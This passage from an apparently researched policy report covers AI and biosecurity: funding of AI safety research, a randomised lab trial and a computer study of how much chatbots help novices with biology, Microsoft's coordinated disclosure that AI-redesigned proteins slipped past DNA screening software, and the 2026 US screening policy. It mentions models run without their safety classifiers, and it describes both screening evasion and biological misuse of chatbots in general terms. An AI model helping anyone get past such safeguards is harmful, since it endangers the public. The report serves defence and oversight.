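Agreeing on triggers in advance would spare officials an argument in the middle of a crisis and help them stay calm when a model merely answers an alarming question, which Panjabi does not consider a trigger. But these actions are slower than the one in 2023. Officials can brief a president within the hour, whereas watermarking and wider screening take years to introduce. They would do little about the event that prompted them and would be more useful if they were already in place. Somebody would also have to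 decide when AI had "substantially" reduced the need for experience, and experts could argue about that for months.

Panjabi also mentions that Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models, one involving a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts. A ban protects only one company's service, so the next useful step would be to make sure other companies and the authorities know.

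The bills, announced on 24 September 2026, have sponsors from both parties in both chambers. One (H.R. 10569 and S. 5502) would give the Department of Homeland Security 45 days to produce a plan for protecting biotechnology as critical infrastructure, without making biotechnology a new official sector. The plan would identify the organisations involved, including Information Sharing and Analysis Organizations, through which companies exchange warnings about security threats. It would also ensure that biotechnology was represented on the relevant councils. The other bill (H.R. 10568 and S. 5522) would make the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responsible for coordinating the protection of genetic data systems.

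This approach best fits Meserole's advice, and it could give some makers of biological models a place to hear about threats. But the sponsors mainly want to protect biotechnology companies and their data from malicious outsiders. That is a different problem from customers misusing chatbots, and neither bill, as the National Law Review summarises them, would require AI companies to report such customers.

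### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum has been more open to outsiders in funding research. In October 2023, its founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million, about what the American testing institute receives in a year. The philanthropic donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

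The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes two early grants that paid for tests of what models know about dangerous biology. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, some with photographs, about solving practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights, a research company, produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which were to be reviewed for information hazards before publication.

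Hersman supports her case for a fusion centre with a result from the virology test: a leading model in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. She adds that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

The AI Safety Fund planned biosecurity and cybersecurity grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for a later round, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call Meridian Institute AI Safety Fund awards* (2024). The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals in four research areas. They received more than $5 million in total, an average of about $455,000 each.

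The California Institute of Technology received a grant to detect proteins that imitate biological threats. The British company Faculty AI received one to automate red-teaming for biosecurity, and SecureBio received one to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. The announcement does not break down the total. If these three grants stayed within the advertised range, together they came to between $1.05 million and $1.8 million.

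Researchers who take this money are studying the products of the companies that provided much of it. The fund's call for biosecurity proposals, *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, addressed this conflict of interest by declaring the fund independent of its funders and promising that critical views would not rule out a grant. At the time, a separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and since then the Forum, which is the companies' own association, has managed the fund and controlled its remaining money.

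At least one recipient has kept its independence. SecureBio complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that evaluators' access varies between developers and that companies often decide for themselves what the tests will cover. The fund would be more convincing as a neutral funder if someone other than the Forum again chose the recipients.

The Forum and Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity funder that supported the protein designers' commitments, have also jointly funded an experiment to test whether novices do better in a real laboratory with help from an AI model. A set of questions cannot replace this kind of experiment.

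## A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices

The experiment funded by the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of AI uplift for novices in a physical laboratory.

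High benchmark scores could not show whether AI helps novices in the laboratory, because a novice also has to ask the right questions, recognise bad answers and do the work by hand. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, so if only one group could use AI, a clear difference in their success would probably be due to the AI.

### Who paid, who helped and who decided

The Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial with grants. It cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors. This researcher and Active Site's staff designed the trial. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

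The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. Outsiders can't normally switch off a company's classifiers, so the developers must have cooperated. Hong and colleagues thank staff at all three companies, and at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for help with design and operations, so all six members of the Forum had some part in the study.

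An outside ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work, and safety officers watched the participants. The materials were low-risk, and the only virus anyone could make was harmless and unable to reproduce by itself. A separate advisory board of ten experts considered whether the results would be dangerous to publish, and authorised publication. Its members included representatives of two of the funders, Chris Meserole of the Forum and Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio.

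Government had a smaller part. Some advisers had government backgrounds, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, but no government agency funded the trial. The trial also did not cover chemistry or any other AI developer's models.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. They received hourly pay and a bonus for staying to the end. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then assigned 77 participants to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The internet group could read websites and watch videos but could not use AI, including AI summaries in search engines. Neither group could ask other people for help.

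Participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each, or 156 hours in all. They received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked.

Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence representing the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure, which the researchers chose before the trial began, was how many people in each group completed all three.

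### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference of one person. The table converts the percentages for each task into numbers of people.

| Task | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 | 42 |
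| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 | 14 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 | 9 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 40 of 64 without it, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main one because it leaves out everyone who gave up early.

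After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 of every 100 novices could do a task with the internet alone, the best guess is that 14 could do it with AI, but anything from 7 to 26 would be compatible with the data.

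This estimate makes a very large effect on the average novice unlikely, at least with the models and conditions of the trial. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since even a doubling lies well inside the interval. The researchers also chose this analysis *post hoc*, after the results were in, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one. Pooling the tasks was still sensible because the main comparison had only nine successes.

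The trial was too small to answer its main question because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. The same people appear at every step of a task, so an early lead tends to carry over to later steps, and the 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Still, they suggest that AI helped some novices get started, which a count of finished tasks would miss.

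The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But they could work only during the sessions, while a determined attacker might spend many months and get much better at using AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

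### How experts reacted

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them: 30 "superforecasters" with good track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. That would have been about 21 people, but only four completed it. The virologists were the furthest off, expecting 40% to complete it with AI and 30% without, perhaps because experts forget how long their own skills took to learn.

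The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though nearly half did not change their answers. This modest shift is the clearest practical effect of the trial so far. The forecasters said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, so they evidently think this kind of experiment measures something relevant.

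### Was it the hands or the advice?

Better chatbots might not raise the low success rates much if the novices failed because they lacked manual skill, but if the chatbots misled them, the protection their failure offers will disappear as the models improve. Joe Torres, the other senior author, told Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

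In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to make a plan on a computer before starting laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so most appeared to have failed in the laboratory.

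But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that only 29 people had a workable plan in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% success rate among all 56. The models had often given incorrect advice at a stage where the researchers expected them to be particularly useful.

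This is good evidence that manual skill was not the only obstacle, but 41% is an upper estimate. People who found a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well even with correct advice. Bad advice from chatbots also can't explain why only 14 people in the internet group completed the task.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible because the advice has improved, but only a laboratory trial with novices can show how much the better advice helps.

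The analysis was not wholly independent, as two of its four authors had helped with the original trial or commented on the paper. SecureBio had also taken a position on the question nine days earlier, when *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warned against relying on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The check was still valuable because it corrected an impression that the original paper had left. It was possible only because the trial's researchers had kept detailed records of what participants asked and did.

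### Novices on a computer

A second study published in February 2026 found a much larger effect, but it involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems.

Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds, worked on longer problems that required programming. Most of the 47 did a single task, either with AI or without it. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

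Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, the researchers had given everyone the most important scientific paper, which probably left less for the AI to add.

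Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets where the researchers had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't show that the novices had become as capable as experts. On many sets the models scored higher alone than with a novice using them, evidently because the novices discarded good answers or asked for the wrong things.

Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is worrying, but the researchers inferred it from what participants wrote about their work, and someone who met a refusal might not have mentioned it. The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people answered all the written questions, some participants had experience testing AI models, and a few found some of the questions online.

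The two studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. One study probably found a large effect and the other did not because they tested different kinds of work, rather than because of the models' age. A novice whose accuracy rises from 5% to 17% has improved a great deal on a test but is still wrong more than four times in five, and in a laboratory one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Computer tests are therefore a poor guide to what a novice could make, though researchers can use them to track how fast the models' advice is improving.

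### Results that arrive late

No sector could easily run a trial like Active Site's alone. A university has laboratories and ethics boards, but it can't remove the safeguards from a commercial chatbot. An AI company can remove them and has plenty of money, but few people would trust its finding that its own product didn't help novices. Biosecurity experts have to judge which tasks are realistic, which are safe and which results can be published, and governments hold some of the relevant knowledge.

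Bringing these parties together takes time. METR reports that the trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work. The participants received GPT-5 only after six weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, probably too late for either to make much difference. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. By then the companies had released newer models.

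The delay matters most for reassuring results. A finding that a model helps novices will probably hold for later and better models, but a finding of little or no help applies only to the models tested. Anyone who cites Active Site's result at the end of 2026 as evidence that chatbots are safe is relying on a test of models more than a year old.

METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies and government institutes run on each new model. If a result was alarming, a company could tighten its safeguards between trials. METR acknowledges that this would not work for a model the developer can't recall after release, which rules out open-weight models.

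*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks in benchmarks, which are quicker to run than laboratory trials, no longer provide useful information about what new models can do. Some hard tasks still do, and recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. This makes laboratory trials more necessary, because low uplift in 2025 may not mean low uplift now.

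Finding people who can organise a trial is harder than funding one. METR estimates that SecureBio's virology test cost $0.4 million and another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, $2.9 million, so the cost of Active Site's trial was within the normal range. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is cheap. But two trials a year at $1.9 million each would take more than a third of the US government testing institute's $10 million budget.

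### The influence of funders

AI companies have an interest in finding that chatbots don't help novices, because such a finding weakens the case for expensive safeguards and strict regulation. Their association helped to pay for the trial, advised on its design and had a seat on the board that authorised publication. The companies would also have welcomed the main result.

Several precautions make it unlikely that this influenced the results. The researchers preregistered the trial, putting their question and main measure on public record before it began, and registered a detailed analysis plan before they learned who had used AI. Two couriers delivered participants' samples under code numbers, so the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. Three outside experts, who also did not know which group participants were in, decided who had attended enough sessions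 for the secondary analysis. Anyone can inspect the computer code behind the results.

After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for the virus task to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. The change would look suspicious if the researchers had known which group it would benefit, but they were still blinded when they made it, and they disclosed it.

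Even when a study is preregistered, a funder can still influence which question researchers ask and whether the results are made public. The funders held only two of the ten seats on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues do not explain whether one member could have blocked publication. RAND, by comparison, states that its clients, donors and grantors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. Active Site could get closer to that standard by asking funders' representatives to stay out of publication decisions, since experts with no stake in the result can judge information hazards just as well.

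Having several funders probably helped, because Sentinel Bio's interests differed from the companies'. Sentinel Bio pays for biosecurity work, and an alarming result would have strengthened the case for that work.

The small number of specialists is harder to deal with. SecureBio wrote the virology test with money from the Forum's AI Safety Fund, helped with the trial, supplied one of the three outside experts, took part in the computer study and then re-analysed the trial. People also move into the industry they study. Hindustan Times reports that Zhang, the computer study's first author, has worked at OpenAI since June 2026. Researchers who hope for such a job may be reluctant to offend a future employer, though Zhang's move, four months after the paper appeared, is not evidence of bias.

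METR suggests that AI companies could pool money for future trials, or that government safety institutes could run them. Pooled funding would make researchers less dependent on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry for their next grant. Government funding would avoid this, and Britain has already used it for a trial in cybersecurity. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that UK AISI commissioned to test whether AI helps less skilled attackers. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, four more than Active Site's trial had.

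## Screening of DNA orders, from industry practice to federal policy

Active Site gave the novices in its trial their materials. Outside the trial, anyone trying to make a pathogen would first have to obtain the DNA, and a commercial supplier that screens orders can refuse to sell it, even if an AI model helped with the design. Suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for about 20 years, and in November 2026 the US government made part of that practice a rule.

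### Why the physical step matters

To find out whether an AI-designed protein works, a biologist needs DNA that encodes it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes the usual process, in which the biologist sends the sequence to a supplier, software checks it, and a vial of DNA arrives within days.

Because screening DNA orders doesn't depend on the model, it is most useful for open models, whose users still have to get the DNA from somewhere. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls DNA suppliers one of the few chokepoints between digital know-how and biological capability. It adds that suppliers bear most of the cost of screening and AI developers very little, which may help explain why the heads of AI companies support it so readily.

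Screening also takes judgement, because suppliers can't refuse every order their software flags. Researchers who study dangerous viruses need DNA from them. When a vaccine laboratory orders part of a dangerous virus, for example, the supplier's software finds a match in its database, and an employee then checks that the laboratory exists and has a good reason to want the material. The supplier can fill the order, delay it or refuse it.

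### Twenty years of voluntary checks

DNA suppliers started screening orders because of events unrelated to AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In 2006, a Guardian reporter ordered parts of the smallpox genome by post (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*). Around that time, private groups were developing screening software that suppliers could choose to use. Epstein et al. describe the whole history as a series of reactions by companies and the government.

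Many people thought voluntary checks were the better approach. *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that regulations are slow to write and hard to update when the technology changes. It favoured industry guidelines, with government policies to encourage responsible behaviour, but admitted that existing efforts were not well coordinated.

The suppliers' own association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, did much of the coordination. It maintains a database of worrying sequences for its members to share. Members need this because governments don't organise their databases of dangerous agents by sequence, so somebody has to work out which stretches of DNA to look for. In 2025 the consortium set up a separate body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, to agree on a list with a wider group of experts.

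The US government at first offered only voluntary guidance. It published a draft in November 2009 and received 22 responses in 60 days. The following October, the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services issued its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), which recommended a baseline for screening. The department also published a response to the comments.

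Suppliers that ignored the screening guidelines could save money, charge less and deliver sooner. In WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University explained that the price of genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly the same. Computers could do most of the work, but a highly paid employee had to spend time on each near match. Gronvall wanted the government to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed the guidelines, so that screening would attract customers rather than drive them away.

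The White House science office adopted this idea in a framework released on 29 April 2024, according to the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Suppliers would declare that they followed the framework, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told researchers in *Customers* (2025) to look for such a declaration before buying. The requirement was to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

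The replacement took 18 months, during which suppliers were unsure what the government expected of them. On 2 October, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that a broader screening standard would apply from 13 October, but that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

### The disclosure led by Microsoft

Suppliers and officials had meanwhile dealt with a more urgent problem in private, using a method from computer security called coordinated disclosure. Under this method, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it and publishes only after it is fixed.

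In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past the screening software that DNA suppliers used. They were preparing a case study for the October summit in Seattle that led to the protein designers' pledge. They worked entirely on computers and did not establish that any of the redesigned proteins would be dangerous.

Senior leaders at Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, two leading suppliers, were the first outsiders to learn of the flaw, and they helped with the tests. At the summit, a small group of participants agreed that it was a "zero-day", a previously unknown flaw with no fix. The US government also learned of it there. The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council,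 had a copy of the paper and advised Horvitz against distributing it.

Horvitz and Wittmann then needed people who could repair the software. Four developers of screening tools joined them: RTX BBN Technologies, Battelle, Aclid, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that offers its screening software for free. A scientist from the University of Birmingham also took part. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN asked whom they could safely tell. The group decided it could tell anyone who already had the tools and skill to find the flaw, since secrecy would not protect against such a person.

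Microsoft's security staff advised the group on procedure. Operating-system companies have handled secret flaws for decades, but biologists had little experience of this. The group met regularly for months, and policymakers and biosecurity organisations also helped prepare and distribute the fixes. In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz says that the confidential work took ten months and ended with a "patch", or software update, sent to DNA suppliers worldwide.

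The group published its results only after that. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* appeared in Science on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the summit, and reports that the patches greatly improved detection. The software's developers co-wrote the paper, so they were partly assessing their own repairs, although it was peer-reviewed. Microsoft gives no figure for how many suppliers installed the update, and the update made no difference at suppliers that don't screen orders at all.

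Even so, this is stronger evidence of useful cooperation than the Frontier Model Forum has offered for its private exchanges, because the public knows what kind of weakness the group found and that several named organisations fixed it. The circumstances were unusually favourable. Few organisations make the software, so a small group could reach most of the people it needed. They all had a similar problem, so none would look worse than its rivals, and Microsoft doesn't compete with DNA suppliers.

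The published list of contributors includes no Chinese organisation, although, according to ChinaTalk, about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. A group that has to keep a secret can't easily invite everyone who needs the update. It can send the update to the others later, but they have no say in how it works.

Horvitz expects new weaknesses to appear as AI improves, so he wants screening tools to be updated regularly, as computers are. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, an opinion article, points out that somebody has to pay for those updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers install them. In 2023 nobody had a duty to do this work, and Microsoft took on much of it because one of its scientists had become worried.

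### Who may see the sensitive data

After the repair, the group had to decide how much to publish. A full account could help someone get past screening, but without the details other scientists could not check the results or build on them. Horvitz and his colleagues consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted complete openness so that scientists could reproduce the work, while others were more concerned about the risk of misuse.

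The solution was to publish the paper but control access to the data and code behind it. As Horvitz explains in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers apply to IBBIS for the material, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS holds the material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most critical software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that is suited to the material they will receive and forbids them to share it.

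The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment, whose size it does not disclose, to run the programme permanently. This matters because research grants usually last a few years, while data can stay sensitive for much longer. Without permanent funding, the committee might eventually have nobody left to answer requests.

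*Science* accepted the arrangement, and Horvitz believes it is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard. Researchers with other risky papers can now cite this as a precedent. Previously, they mostly had to choose between publishing everything and leaving out details that reviewers and readers would want.

IBBIS helped to write the paper, makes one of the screening tools that such research might criticise, and runs the system that controls access to the data. These roles could conflict, though the expert committee makes favouritism less likely. IBBIS could reassure outsiders further by publishing how many requests it receives, how long it takes to answer them and why it refuses some, without revealing anything about the flaw.

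### What the November 2026 policy requires

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA), 15 months after the deadline President Trump had set. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms.

Under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another organisation, may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

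To qualify, a supplier must screen every order above a short minimum length with a tool or service that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The records could help investigators trace a purchase long after the supplier shipped it.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Researchers with federal life-science funding | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science funding |
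| Evidence that a supplier screens | The supplier's own declaration | A screener verified by NIST, and test attacks on suppliers and screeners |
| Suspicious orders | The government asked suppliers to report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Benchtop machines | Rules covered their sale | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |

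The rule for benchtop machines closes a loophole, because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without sending an order to a supplier for screening. The policy requires permission for each job the machine runs, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

The change in reporting also affects how companies and government cooperate. In 2024 a supplier had to decide whether to report an odd order to the authorities. Now the screener reports the flagged order directly, and the supplier reports any concern it can't resolve. Investigators who receive reports from many suppliers might notice a customer who spreads orders among several suppliers. They will also receive many false alarms, since legitimate scientists order worrying sequences too. NIST has yet to set the timelines and procedures.

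Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. They may also face action under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities will have a strong reason to monitor what their laboratories buy. Many protein designers had already promised in 2024 to use only suppliers that screen orders, and those with federal grants will have to do so as a condition of their funding.

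The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days and reaches full force in October 2027. In that time, NIST must write the standards for screening and verification, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their checks. NIST already runs a Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences programme and has published data for testing screening tools. But the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

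### Reactions to the policy

Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy but also pointed out problems with it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; Wang, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in Science, includes several of their comments. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse and was glad that the government had finally begun to act.

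Their main criticism is that private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal research money can still buy DNA from any supplier. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen all their customers anyway, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get dangerous DNA. A supplier that serves both kinds of customer might well do so, because running two systems is inconvenient. But NTI notes that nothing requires this, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy encourages applying its requirements to all orders but provides no way to make that happen.

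This is a serious weakness because the researchers the policy covers are already among the easiest to identify. They work at known institutions, and a funding agency has read their plans. Someone who wanted to cause harm would be more likely to avoid federal grants and their paperwork. The policy could still make it harder for such a person to find a supplier if it leads companies across most of the market to screen orders.

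Esvelt also finds some key wording vague and worries that a determined buyer could exploit it. Gronvall objects that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Many laboratories already own older machines, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say that, as far as they can tell, no one in the world works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

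Funding is the other common worry. Endy warns that NIST has a lot of work to finish in a short time and may not get the money for it. Congress has given NIST's AI testing institute only a small budget, even though politicians call its work urgent. If NIST verifies screeners slowly, suppliers can't qualify on time, and the government would have to either delay the rule or leave researchers with very few places to buy DNA. Esvelt also expects university biosafety officers to have much more work.

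Gronvall's broadest objection is that screening synthetic DNA leaves open other ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen, and that the policy applies only in the United States. She regards screening as necessary but would put more money into vaccines, hospitals and other preparations for any pandemic, natural or deliberate. The two aims are compatible but compete for the same budgets. Screening costs less, but vaccines and hospitals still work when every earlier safeguard has failed.

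### Bills to cover everyone else

Only Congress can extend the duty to suppliers whose customers don't depend on federal grants. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting such a law, along with scientists, security experts from both parties and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The Foundation for American Innovation helped to organise the letter (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the signatories asked Congress to set uniform screening and record-keeping rules for all manufacturers that session.

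On the day of the letter, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) cited the 2023 disclosure in arguing for modern screening, because it had shown that the safeguards could fail and that people could improve them. The example supports regular testing more than it supports a law, since everyone involved in the disclosure had volunteered. It still helps the case for a law, because a supplier that didn't screen would have remained vulnerable to the same kind of order.

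The more ambitious bill is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that it would make screening mandatory for every supplier that sells to customers in the United States, with audits and test attacks to check compliance. The bill would also have the government review its existing biosecurity powers. Representatives August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan have a narrower bill. A third proposal, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would direct NIST to write technical standards, though NIST has already been asked to do much of this work under the November policy.

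NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate and House bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines. The Commerce Department would have one year to write binding rules and would review them every two years, and NIST would test the screeners, including against AI-designed sequences. NTI hopes Congress will pass the law early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

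A law would also last longer than the present policy, which a future president could revise or withdraw. For example, suppliers had a year to prepare for the requirement in the 2024 framework, but nine days after it took effect, the government announced that it would change or replace the framework. A company that expects the rules to change with each administration may put off buying the systems it needs to comply.

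Even an American law would not cover foreign suppliers that sell only outside the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could persuade companies abroad to screen without a treaty. A supplier in Shanghai that wants orders from American universities would have to meet American standards, and might then apply them to all its customers. This is plausible for large exporters, but a small company with only local customers would have no reason to change. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules, and ChinaTalk recommends putting screening on the agenda for talks between the United States and China, because it is narrow, fairly easy to verify and does not conflict with either country's strong interests.

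### What voluntary practice could and could not do

The government would have had little to regulate if companies and non-profits had not first developed screening voluntarily. They wrote the screening software, built a shared database and learned how to question customers without losing them. The 2023 disclosure showed how to test and repair screening software, and the policy now calls for NIST to run such tests regularly. People with screening experience also worked on policy. Tessa Alexanian, for example, developed IBBIS's free screening tool, took part in the disclosure and advised on several policies before she joined Sentinel Bio in November to run its DNA security work.

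Suppliers that screened voluntarily could not make their competitors join them. They also could not prove to outsiders that they screened well, since each supplier vouched for itself. Competitors that don't join are the bigger problem, because a person who wants dangerous DNA needs only one careless supplier. The policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards. Free tools from IBBIS and SecureDNA reduce the cost of screening, but a supplier must still connect the tools to its ordering system and pay someone to examine flagged orders.

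Sentinel Bio has set four targets for 2030, which give a fair idea of how much remains to be done:

- More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers.
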